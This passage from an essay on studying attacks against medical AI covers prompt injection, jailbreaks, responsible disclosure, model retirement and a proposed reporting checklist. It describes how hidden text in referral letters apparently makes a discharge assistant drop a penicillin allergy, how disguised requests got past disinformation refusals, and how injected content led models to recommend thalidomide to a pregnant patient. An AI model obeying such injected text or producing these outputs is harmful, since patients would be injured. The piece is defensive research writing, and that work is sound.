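Every case contained an invented detail, so the 66% is not the rate at which models make things up when they read ordinary notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, gives some idea of that rate for one tool. Evaluators found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). The study differed from Omar and colleagues' in tool, task and definition, so the gap between the two figures does not measure the effect of the planted details.

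A red team might never have thought to look for several of the errors in the African study. The tool expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level. Testing with ordinary notes finds problems like these because the notes contain local abbreviations and reflect conditions that testers elsewhere do not know about.

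The warning's effect may carry over to patient care better than the failure rates do. The warning reduced hallucinations by a third on average and by more than half for GPT-4o. If the other steps in the chain stay the same, harm from invented details would fall in the same proportion, however rare those details are. A hospital could therefore have a reason to add the warning without knowing how many patients it would protect.

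That reasoning fails if the warning changes how the model handles correct information. A model warned about invented tests might start to dismiss real but unusual ones, which would harm ordinary patients. Researchers could check this by including cases with real but unusual tests and counting how often the model wrongly rejects those tests.

Newer models do not necessarily do better on this test. Respan describes a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

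Omar and colleagues' larger study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, put medical misinformation into hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts. The study used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to a commentary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Mount Sinai's announcement gives smaller totals, which may describe only part of the work.

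Models accepted mistakes in realistic discharge notes more often than mistakes in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). An average across the sources would therefore describe neither a hospital tool nor a consumer chatbot well. The discharge assistant reads clinical documents, so the result for discharge notes is the relevant one. The doctors who check its drafts may also tend to trust hospital notes, which would make the second and third steps in the chain fail together.

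### Why attackers are different

These are good reasons not to treat a red-teaming result as a measure of everyday risk, but they can be taken too far. Attackers search for an input that works and then reuse it, rather than drawing inputs at random from ordinary use. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Gemini 3.0 Pro refused all 30 direct requests for health disinformation but complied with all 30 requests that used one kind of disguise.

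An attacker can also change several steps in the chain at once. Someone who knows that the invented hospital's pharmacists do not work weekends could tamper with letters for patients due to go home on a Saturday. This would make hidden text more common and the omissions harder to catch. An estimate based on the average letter and the average discharge would miss both effects.

How often a severe failure occurs may not matter much to the decision to fix it. Lee and colleagues found a repeatable way to make leading models recommend thalidomide to a simulated pregnant patient. A developer does not need to know how many pregnant patients will encounter that attack before trying to block it. Even a rare failure can affect many people when a model is widely used. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health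 and wellness advice. A failure that affected one in a million of them would affect about 230 people every week.

Showing that an attack is possible is enough to justify a fix with no side effects, but a fix that makes ordinary care worse also requires some estimate of how often the attack will happen. The invented hospital's filter for hidden text at first deleted a medication list from one letter in 300, when perhaps one letter in 10,000 contained an attack. Until staff adjusted the filter, it could easily have harmed more patients than it protected.

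Researchers also need to identify who would be harmed. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes its disinformation test as a simulated red-teaming experiment "rather than a reflection of routine clinical use". Even the most resistant model produced disinformation in 35 of 50 cases over four rounds of attack. The article notes that many Chinese hospitals use DeepSeek and warns that the model's plausible falsehoods could mislead clinical judgement. But the people in the test deliberately asked for disinformation, which a hospital doctor has little reason to do. The more likely victims are members of the public who read disinformation that someone else asked the model to write. Protecting them may require different safeguards from those that protect a doctor using the same model.

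### How medicine treats single cases

Drug safety offers a precedent for acting on a danger before anyone knows how common it is. Doctors, pharmacists and patients report suspected reactions to regulators. Regulators use these reports to spot possible dangers, not to calculate rates, because many reactions go unreported and the number of people who took the drug is often uncertain. To judge whether the drug was responsible, assessors check whether the reaction began after the first dose, eased when the patient stopped the drug and returned if the patient took it again. They also consider whether something else could explain the reaction.

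Red-teamers can remove the hidden text from a referral letter and put it back, much as a doctor can stop a drug and give it again. They can repeat this as often as they like without hurting anyone, so their evidence about what caused the bad output can be much stronger than a doctor's evidence about what caused a rash. Unlike the doctor, though, they have not observed an injury, only an output that might cause one.

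Crystal Chang and colleagues compare red teaming with the monitoring of drugs after they go on sale. Both can reveal problems that earlier testing missed, but drug monitoring collects events among people who took the drug, while red-teamers create the events themselves. Laboratory toxicity tests are a closer match because they use high doses to find out what a drug can damage, and researchers don't treat the results as the rate of damage in patients.

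A few observations can justify withdrawing a drug. Thalidomide's manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to severe malformations in babies, although nobody yet had a reliable estimate of the risk. Unlike Lee and colleagues' evidence, Lenz's concerned children who had already been harmed.

In some reports, a chatbot's answer did lead to an injury. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, then arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, and the top of the normal range is 7.3.

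Every step of the chain happened in this case, which began with an ordinary question about diet. The case proves that the sequence is possible but can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm.

Illingworth later put the man's question to four chatbots, and none of them made the same mistake. If a patient takes a drug again and the reaction does not return, doctors have some reason to doubt that the drug caused it. The chatbots' better answers are weaker evidence, because companies keep replacing their models and the version the man used may no longer have been available. To repeat the test properly, an investigator needs the original conversation, its date and access to the same version of the model.

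## How can an attack study be checked without spreading the attack?

Checking an attack study also requires the original conversation, but that conversation contains the attack. If the testers of the discharge assistant publish their hidden text, other researchers can repeat the experiment, but anyone who can edit a referral letter can also carry out the attack.

Medical publishing mostly favours full disclosure. Under CHART, authors should report all prompts and responses. Under the Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head and Neck Surgery's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* policy, authors who use AI to produce research results should provide the full prompt, the time and date of the query, and the tool's version. Following such a rule literally in a prompt-injection study would mean publishing a working attack.

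However, some publishers also have rules that can limit what is published. Springer's policy on *Dual Use Research of Concern* covers legitimate research that others could misuse, and requires the benefit of publishing it to outweigh the risk. Editors may seek expert advice, arrange a separate peer review of the risk, or decline the paper, and the publisher may remove work it has already published. The policy's examples are biosecurity, nuclear and chemical threats, but the list is open-ended. An editor could therefore apply it to a study of an attack on a medical chatbot, though authors have to guess whether one will.

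### How three teams shared their evidence

Crystal Chang and colleagues released the prompts from *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* as a benchmark, and Pan and colleagues later reused some of them on newer models. The release carried little risk because most of the prompts were clinical questions, which are useless to an attacker.

Lee and colleagues had more reason for caution, since their attack could work in other conversations. They published only redacted examples of the attack and restricted access to the full text.

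*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) prints its prompts in full and reports whether the failures recurred. At a workshop in August 2024, 46 participants, 18 of them with a clinical background, worked in 12 groups. Each group had about two hours to try realistic clinical requests on four models and report any response that might cause harm. The organisers told participants to assume that the user meant well, so the prompts contain no attacks. In one prompt, the user asked which of two patients should have priority for a liver transplant but gave a disease severity score for only one of them. The model treated the other patient's score as lower and ranked the patients on that basis.

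Participants reported 32 prompts that produced a failure. Two to four months later, the organisers reran them on the original models and on others.

| Model in the retest | Recurrence of failures first found on that model | Recurrence of failures first found on other models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 of 17 | 4 of 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8 of 9 | 16 of 22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 of 5 | 11 of 21 |
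| Mistral 7B | 3 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | None to retest | 17 of 26 |
| All | 27 of 37 (73%) | 62 of 103 (60%) |

The Gemini figures are too high. The paper's prompt-by-prompt results match them only if five other outcomes count as recurrences. In four, Gemini declined to answer, although Balazadeh and colleagues describe its refusals to interpret medical images as a safeguard. In the fifth, a vague answer replaced one that had told the user what they seemed to want to hear. Without these five, the totals are 26 of 37 (70%) and 58 of 103 (56%).

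Some failures would probably have disappeared even if no company had changed its model. Mistral 7B is a downloadable model that stays the same unless someone installs a new release, yet only half of its failures recurred. Participants reported prompts that had just produced a failure, so the collection probably includes some that fail only occasionally. The paper gives one result per prompt and model, which isn't enough to distinguish chance from a change of version. Running each prompt several times, both on the day and later, would have made that possible.

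The paper also shows how easily a report can leave unclear which model was tested. It describes the Llama model used at the workshop as Llama-30B, Llama 3 70B and Llama3.1-8B in different places.

### What has to stay private

Most of the material in an attack study is safe to publish. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the clinical scenarios, control dialogues and scoring in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Publishing the models' bad answers would reveal no dangerous secrets either, because medical journals already report that thalidomide causes birth defects. The risky part is the injected text, which someone could copy into another conversation.

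A team in this position could therefore publish its logs with the injected text removed. It would also have to check the models' answers for that text, because models sometimes repeat their instructions. In the flagship test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro referred to the injected content from the first turn. Studies of health disinformation need more care, since a model's output may be a well-written false claim that someone could post as is.

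Withholding the attack gives only limited protection. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks, each effective against many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. The research combined simple, public techniques. Redacting one paragraph in a medical journal would hardly hinder a skilled attacker, though it might hinder a less skilled one. Redaction is still worthwhile if other researchers can get the text another way.

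### Telling the developer first

Software security handles this problem with a standard practice called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the company privately and agrees to wait for a limited period, often about 90 days, before publishing, so that the company has time to fix it. Because the wait is limited, the company can't suppress the finding by ignoring it. If several companies are affected, a coordinator can contact all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988.

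Many AI companies are not set up to receive reports of attacks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. For 96 of them (36%), Piao and colleagues could find no policy, or even an email address for security reports. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks, and another seven explicitly refused reports about AI. Companies most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations.

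The largest developers accept some reports, but their programmes are poorly suited to reports of unsafe medical advice. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks. It covers third-party prompt injection if the attack works at least 50% of the time and makes an agent, a system that acts on the user's behalf, do something harmful or leak the user's data. OpenAI may also consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

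The hidden text in the referral letters might qualify, depending on how the testers described it. The attack succeeds 40% of the time across all 50 letters, which is below the threshold. But a single letter that makes the assistant omit the allergy in nine out of ten runs would be well above it. The testers would also have to persuade OpenAI that a drafting tool is an agent, or that a missing allergy leads directly to harm.

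OpenAI's private programme, the OpenAI Bio Bounty, pays up to $50,000 for jailbreaks related to biological misuse. Anthropic's open programme for Claude Fable 5 accepts only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a report of a serious jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave search for jailbreaks and would benefit from better reporting channels, but the survey by Piao and colleagues supports their complaint.

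Medical researchers should read the terms of a company's private reporting programme before they submit a finding. OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in theirs to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's programme forbids participants to disclose even a resolved jailbreak without consent, so a researcher who reported a finding through it could lose the right to publish that finding.

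Researchers can also report flaws through a coordinator. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called for shared reporting systems and better protection for outside researchers. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) then surveyed 12 existing systems, consulted 49 experts and built a tool that prepares one report for many recipients. Its form has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain that the tool is still a demonstration and delivers reports to only a few organisations. One recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts review the report and contact affected companies if they think it is warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

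Giving wide notice of a flaw makes sense because the same flaw often affects several models, as Ruth Appel points out in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. In the workshop retest, more than half of the failures recurred when the organisers tried the same prompt on a different model.

The threat model determines who most needs to know. In Lee and colleagues' flagship test, the attack ran in the patient's browser. A model's developer can train the model to resist strange instructions but cannot remove malicious code from someone's computer. The company that runs the medical website might be able to do more. For the discharge assistant, the testers should tell the supplier, the developer of the underlying model and the hospitals that use it. They should tell the hospitals without waiting for a fix, because hospitals could protect patients immediately by no longer giving the assistant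 outside letters. Anthropic similarly allows itself to publish flaws it finds in other organisations' software early if that would help defenders against attacks already under way.

A paper should state whom the authors told, when and by what route, what they sent, what reply they received, and whether they tested the fix. If they told nobody, they should give the reason. The main text of Lee and colleagues' article does not mention any notice to developers. A good statement needs only a few sentences, as in this invented example:

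*We sent the supplier and the model's developer ten letters and the resulting drafts on 2 March. The developer replied that the problem was out of scope. The supplier released a fix on 20 April. On 4 May the assistant omitted the allergy from 2 of our original 50 drafts (previously 20) and from 15 of 50 drafts based on new letters.*

The last figure is the most useful because it suggests that the supplier blocked the wording of the original letters without fixing the underlying weakness. A paper that says only "we notified the vendor" gives readers none of this information.

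### Why results expire

Lee and colleagues tested six models, and their article appeared on 19 December 2025. The table shows what had happened to those models by early December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent pages from OpenAI and Google.

| Model | Experiment | Availability from its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Main | Retired on 20 April 2026 |
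| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Main | Shut down on 1 June 2026 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Main | Due to shut down on 14 January 2027 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Flagship | Retired on 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Flagship | Due to shut down on 11 December 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flagship | Limited since September 2026 to people who had already used Gemini 2.5 models |

Within a year of the article's publication, four of the six models will have been retired. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the models and hopes to make them available again one day.

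A provider can also replace a model while its old name still works. On 8 October 2026, Google began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been on general release for eight weeks, less time than many papers spend in peer review. A researcher who repeated an old test under the old name would get answers from the new model with no error message, and might mistakenly report that the attack no longer worked on the original. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, which is inconvenient but makes this mistake less likely.

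Reassuring results also go out of date because attackers improve. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, reports that by January 2026, 198,000 attempts against one of Anthropic's defences had produced no universal jailbreak. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a new jailbreaking method. A safety claim therefore needs a date even if the model stays the same.

An old result can still be useful. If an attack worked on Claude 3 Haiku in 2025, that remains true, and the method may suggest tests for newer models. But readers need to know exactly what the researchers tested.

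| What to record | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier, and the name the service returned with each answer | The requested name may lead to a different model |
| Access route: the developer's interface, a cloud company or a public website | Versions, filters and retirement dates differ |
| Date and time of every run | An update may fall in the middle of the experiment |
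| Settings, including any the researchers could not change | They affect how much answers vary |
| System prompt, meaning the standing instructions given before the conversation | A medical product's safety rules may be in it |
| Safeguards switched on, such as input filters | The attack may have had to get past them |

A model can be withdrawn from one service months before another. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives 23 August 2026 as the shutdown date for Claude 3 Haiku, four months after Anthropic retired the model from its own service. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it available to software developers.

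Providers are removing some settings that checklists ask for. Google deprecated temperature in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the October version of its interface. Authors who use these services can no longer set a low temperature to make answers more consistent, so they should state this and run each case several times.

The logs also become more valuable once a model is retired, so Lee and colleagues' logs are more important now than when the article came out. While a model is available, a reader with access to the attack can run it again. After the model is retired, the saved answers are the only evidence left, and a second team can check the original judge only by scoring them again.

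### Retesting before publication

Once a paper is accepted, journals could reasonably ask authors to rerun a small part of the study on current models. Lee and colleagues' flagship test used only 30 short dialogues, including controls. Repeating it would take little computing, although someone would still have to judge the answers. The authors should also run the old model alongside the new one if it is still available. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a different result comes from the new model, a change in the surrounding software or chance.

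If the attack still works in a retest, hospitals know that the problem is current. If it fails, readers learn only that this attack no longer works, since a slightly different one might. Journals should still publish the study when the attack fails, because rejecting it would reward companies for replacing models quickly and leave readers without a record of what went wrong. One dated retest is enough for a paper, and other researchers can test later releases if they can obtain the materials.

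### Three levels of access

The simplest arrangement is to divide the materials by risk.

| Level | Contents | Who has access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Class of attack, threat model, scenarios, controls, scoring rule, result of every run, redacted answers | Everyone | Readers cannot repeat the exact attack |
| Controlled | Full attack text and unredacted logs | Approved researchers, affected companies and hospitals | Staff time, leaks, unfair refusals |
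| Independent rerun | The experiment itself, repeated by another team | The team doing the rerun, which publishes its results | Money, delay, expert judges |

The public level would have shown readers which of the two counts of control failures in Lee and colleagues' article is right, but not whether the attack text matched its description. Naming the class of attack gives criminals a small hint, but using text that is invisible on a screen is already a well-known trick.

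Lee and colleagues offer controlled access to editors and "qualified reviewers", which may exclude a hospital that is deciding whether to keep using a product. Authors also change jobs, stop answering email and have an interest in refusing their critics. A journal or university could instead hold a dated copy and publish its criteria for access. But every extra copy makes a leak more likely, and strict criteria will favour people at well-known institutions. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed an independent panel to settle disputes about reported flaws, and a similar panel could hear appeals from people who are refused access.

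An independent rerun is the strongest check because it can catch mistakes in how the first team ran the attack and judged the answers. It is also the most expensive, mainly because clinicians have to score the answers again. Government institutes in the UK and US already test leading models for their developers, but they could not take on every medical paper. Another university group could do most of this work.

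The rerun can be small. Suppose a second team picks ten of the 50 referral letters at random and runs each one once with the hidden text. If the attack succeeds 40% of the time, the chance of seeing no omissions is only about 0.6%. Ten letters could therefore expose a result that does not replicate at all, though they could not distinguish a 40% success rate from 25%. Journals could save larger reruns for papers likely to change what hospitals buy or switch off.

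The rerun has to start early, whatever its size, because the tested model may be retired. If a journal had commissioned a rerun on the day Lee and colleagues' article appeared, the second team would have had four months before Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku.

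## What should clinicians, regulators and machine-learning researchers require?

Another team can rerun an attack study only if the original team described it fully, and no existing medical guideline covers everything the other team would need. The 11 items below are a proposed supplement, which authors could print as a one-page table alongside the guideline they already follow. No journal requires this set, and nobody has tested whether it improves papers.

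### A reporting set for attack studies

Each item lets readers check a particular claim. The idea comes from safety engineering, where a developer may write a safety case. A safety case breaks one broad claim about a system into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant whose safeguards should stop novices from using it to cause large-scale harm. Red teaming supports the paper's main claim only if the test requests resemble real ones, the safeguards tested are no stronger than those in use, the testers are more competent than the likely attackers, and the model behaves in the test as it does in use.

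Most medical papers argue that a system can fail. This claim needs less support than a claim that a system won't fail, because a dangerous answer is a real failure even if unskilled testers got it by making odd requests.

| Item | What authors state | What readers can check | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Existence, test rate, comparison or care risk, named in the abstract | All claims: whether the evidence is of the right kind | New |
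| 2. Threat model | Who the attacker is, their aim and access, what the system trusts | Existence and care risk: who could cause the failure, and how | New, apart from foreseeable misuse in REFINE (6.4) |
| 3. System tested | Version, dates, settings, standing instructions, filters | Existence and comparison: what failed, and with which protections | TRIPOD-LLM (6a, 6c) and CHART; filters are new |
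| 4. Cases | Who wrote or chose them, what they discarded, what instructions testers received | Test rate: which cases the rate covers | TRIPOD-LLM (5e, 9a) and CHART (5a); testers' instructions are new |
| 5. Attempts | Attempts per case, total effort, rule for stopping | Test rate and comparison: how much the result owes to persistence | REFINE (3.2); the stopping rule is new |
| 6. Control | Failure rate on the same cases without the attack | Existence: whether the attack caused the failure | Partly CHART (2b) |
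| 7. Judge | Who judged, by what rule, how well judges agreed, whether they knew which cases were attacked | Test rate and comparison: how far judging errors could change the result | TRIPOD-LLM (7c, 7d, 8c); blinding to the attack is new |
| 8. Severity | How much harm each failure could do, graded separately from success | Care risk: what injuries could follow | Partly CHART (10c) and REFINE (5.5) |
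| 9. Results by scenario | Successes and attempts for each scenario and model | Test rate: whether a few scenarios account for it | Builds on CHART (8) |
| 10. Disclosure | Whom the authors told, the reply, any retest, who can see withheld material | Existence: whether the weakness remains | Notice to developers is new |
| 11. Limits | Which steps between the test and a patient's injury the study did not measure | Care risk: what an estimate would still need | Existing items on limitations, made more specific |

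The first item would probably change papers the most. If Lee and colleagues had named their claims in the abstract, a reviewer could have asked which of them covered the "imminent threat" in the conclusion.

### The set filled in

Here is how the testers of the discharge-summary assistant might complete the set. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Existence and test rate. No claim about other products or about the number of patients at risk. |
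| 2. Threat model | The attacker can edit a referral letter before it arrives, but cannot log in to the hospital's systems or see the draft. The aim is to have a penicillin allergy left out. The assistant trusts outside letters as fully as the hospital's own notes. |
| 3. System tested | Version 4.2, on a test copy of the records system, 9 to 13 February 2026. Default settings and the supplier's standing instructions. No filter for hidden text. |
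| 4. Cases | Ten invented patients. Two testers, told to make the draft omit the allergy, wrote 20 letters for each patient. They kept the five per patient that worked best on version 4.1. |
| 5. Attempts | One draft per letter with hidden text and one without. The testers spent 60 hours and stopped at 200 letters, as planned. |
| 6. Control | The assistant omitted the allergy from 20 of 50 drafts with hidden text and 5 of 50 without. Sixteen letters failed only with hidden text, one failed only without it, and four failed both ways. |
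| 7. Judge | Two pharmacists, who did not know which letters contained hidden text, checked whether each draft mentioned the allergy. They agreed on 97 of 100 drafts (kappa 0.92), and a third pharmacist settled the rest. |
| 8. Severity | With hidden text, four drafts also recommended a penicillin and 16 only left out the allergy. Without it, the figures were zero and five. |
| 9. Results by scenario | Long charts: 16 of 25 with hidden text, 4 of 25 without. Short charts: 4 of 25 with, 1 of 25 without. |
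| 10. Disclosure | We told the supplier and the model's developer on 2 March. The supplier released a fix on 20 April. On 4 May the assistant failed on 2 of the original 50 letters and 15 of 50 new ones. Approved researchers and affected hospitals can see the letters. |
| 11. Limits | We did not measure how often letters contain hidden text or how often doctors miss an omission. The 40% applies to letters chosen because they worked. On all 200 letters the rate was 12%. |

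A hospital can judge its own risk better from the breakdown by chart length than from the overall 40%. Hidden text added 12 omissions in 25 letters for patients with long charts, but three in 25 for patients with short ones. A geriatric ward, where most charts are long, therefore has more reason to worry than a day-surgery unit.

Readers can also see that the evidence is thinner than 50 letters might suggest. An exact 95% interval around 20 of 50 runs from 26% to 55%, but the letters concern only ten patients, so the real uncertainty is greater. The abstract could fairly read: *Hidden text in referral letters made the assistant omit a penicillin allergy from 20 of 50 drafts, compared with 5 of 50 without it. We chose letters that had worked on an earlier version.*

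### Does medicine need another checklist?

Many editors would object that medicine already has too many checklists. Cabello and colleagues counted 26 reporting guides for clinical AI studies before TRIPOD-LLM, CHART or REFINE appeared. The appraisal and reporting tools in their review include one with three items and another with 56. Each new guideline makes it harder for authors to find the right one.

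This is a good reason to keep the set short and attach it to something that already exists, but a weaker reason to do without one, because readers can't interpret an attack study without the missing items. Most of these items also take little effort to report, since the team already has the information, such as the result of a control it ran or the date it told the supplier. Running the control, blinding the judges and grading severity require more resources, but a team that skipped them has a problem with its study as well as its report.

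An extension could even reduce the work of reporting. TRIPOD-LLM's codes currently require laboratory attack studies to address some checklist items about patient data or clinical outcomes, which these studies lack. If the guideline's developers added a category for attack studies, they could mark those items as not applicable.

TRIPOD-LLM is the better guideline to extend because its scope includes tools that summarise patient charts, even though it is worded for prediction. CHART has better items on prompts and sample size, but extending it would leave out the discharge assistant unless CHART's developers also widened its scope. They could instead adopt the same 11 items for chatbot studies, so that authors would have only one version to follow.

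A standalone guideline could cover attacks on image models, and on agents that order tests or change prescriptions, without borrowing terms from other kinds of research. It would also be easier to find. However, its developers would need to run a full consensus process, and the systems it covered might change in the meantime. A standalone guideline makes sense only if the developers of TRIPOD-LLM and CHART decline to act, or if attacks on agents need many reporting items of their own. Whichever group does the work should include security researchers.

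### Questions for clinicians and hospitals

A pharmacist who reads that an attack succeeded in 94.4% of dialogues first needs to know whether the researchers tested the product their hospital uses. Lee and colleagues tested general-purpose models directly. A hospital's assistant may use one of those models, but with different instructions, filters and permissions. The supplier should be able to name the exact model and say whether anyone has attacked the finished product, and if it cannot, it has probably not run the test.

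Who receives the model's output also matters. In Lee and colleagues' scripts, a patient received the advice with no clinician involved. A doctor who approves the discharge assistant's drafts might catch a recommendation of thalidomide immediately, but nothing in the draft would reveal an omitted allergy. Goh and colleagues give the example of a discharge assistant that may prepare medication changes but needs a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list. This would work better if the screen showed the chart's allergy list beside the draft.

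The third question, about data flows, is the one hospitals can best answer themselves. Staff can list every source of text that the assistant reads and who can write to each one. For the discharge assistant, the list might include referral letters, scanned documents, messages from patients and the hospital's own notes. If the assistant never reads patients' messages, an attacker can't use the same route as Lee and colleagues, but could still use the letters.

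A local test can then be small. Goh and colleagues recommend evaluating models on cases that reflect the local mix of patients. The hospital could take 50 invented charts that use its own abbreviations and templates, run each through a copy of the system with and without an attack, and have blinded judges assess the outputs.

A few failures would be enough reason for the hospital to stop sending outside letters to the assistant that afternoon and look for a better fix later. If none of the 50 attacked drafts failed, the true failure rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 5.8% (the one-sided 95% limit), and a different attack might work. The hospital should therefore repeat the test after each update, so its contract should require the supplier to announce updates. The contract should also allow the hospital to run attacks and publish the results.

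Goh and colleagues propose that IT security staff verify where a model came from and whether anyone checked it for hidden triggers, while a clinical governance committee oversees the evaluation of its clinical performance. They also suggest limiting a new system to clearly bounded functions at first. They did not test their proposal in a hospital. The division of labour is sensible, but someone also has to connect the two groups, because security staff may not realise that a missing allergy is dangerous and the committee may not know that a letter can contain invisible text.

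### What machine-learning researchers should add

Machine-learning researchers usually know how to report versions and attempts, but they often score an attack by whether the model complied with a harmful request. That rule suits jailbreaks but works poorly for much medical harm, where the user may have asked a good question and the danger may lie in what the answer omits. When the discharge assistant leaves out an allergy, for example, the doctor using it has not made a harmful request. Researchers should define the clinical failure first and then grade its severity.

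They should also involve clinicians from the relevant specialty before they write the cases. Yu Chang and colleagues recorded the expertise behind each study in their review. One study of advice on acid reflux used experts who were not gastroenterologists. Another tested whether small talk affected ChatGPT's answers to questions from across medicine, but relied on specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology. Experts from outside the relevant field can spot an absurd answer, but they may miss a subtly wrong dose or the omission of a follow-up test that any specialist in that field would expect.

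A team could have a model judge every response and clinicians score only a random sample, plus any response the model graded as severe. The random sample shows how often the model misses harm, which reviewing only the flagged responses would not.

The instructions researchers give testers can influence the results of adversarial testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and the rest automated. The instructions differed along 13 dimensions, including length, the use of examples, the testers' expertise and the time allowed. Some teams published their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others reported red teaming without describing the instructions.

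Feffer and colleagues then used an AI attacker to test the effect of instructions. They took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three types of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version, a program refined them, and the team tried them on five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. The attacker, the refinement method and the judge stayed the same.

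| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Description of the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of attacks or harms | Without 14.4%, with 21.7% |
| Definition of harm | Without 18.7%, with 15.1% |

The result for examples is the largest but not the most secure, because Feffer and colleagues assigned only the type of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so something else about those sets could explain the differences, as the researchers acknowledge. The pattern for detail also varies with the type of harm. Success fell steadily as instructions about physical harm and autonomy became more specific, and the rebound occurred only for psychological harm.

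Attacks on the largest of the five models succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm", but about 5% of the time when they named loss of life or a particular poison. Feffer and colleagues think the explicit wording triggered refusals. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide but recommended methotrexate, so testers told to look only for thalidomide would have reported that the model resisted.

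Feffer and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that an attack success rate is "uninterpretable" without the instructions behind it. The differences in the table, of two to seven percentage points, are too small to explain the gap between a failure rate of 94% under attack and 4% in the controls, but they could easily reverse the order of two similar models. In Feffer and colleagues' statistical model, a typical change in the type of harm altered the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model altered them by a factor of 1.31.

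The experiment used AI attackers and no medical cases, so pharmacists or doctors might respond to instructions differently. Authors should still report the instructions they gave their testers. Authors can describe the instructions along the 13 dimensions instead if publishing the full text would help attackers.

### What regulators already require

Lee and colleagues state that American and European regulations "lack adversarial-robustness requirements or mandatory red-team evaluation". The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

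| Rule | Status | What it covers | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law, section 524B | Binding | Reasonable assurance of cybersecurity | Makers of "cyber devices" |
| US premarket cybersecurity guidance | Final, not binding | Threat modelling, misuse cases, penetration testing | Makers of devices with cybersecurity risks |
| US guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Inputs designed to deceive a model, penetration testing | Makers of AI-enabled devices |
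| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Resilience against attacks, including adversarial inputs | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since August 2025 | Documented adversarial testing | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |

**United States.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress added section 524B to the law in 2022. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it requires manufacturers of cyber devices to "demonstrate reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". Broadly, a cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack.

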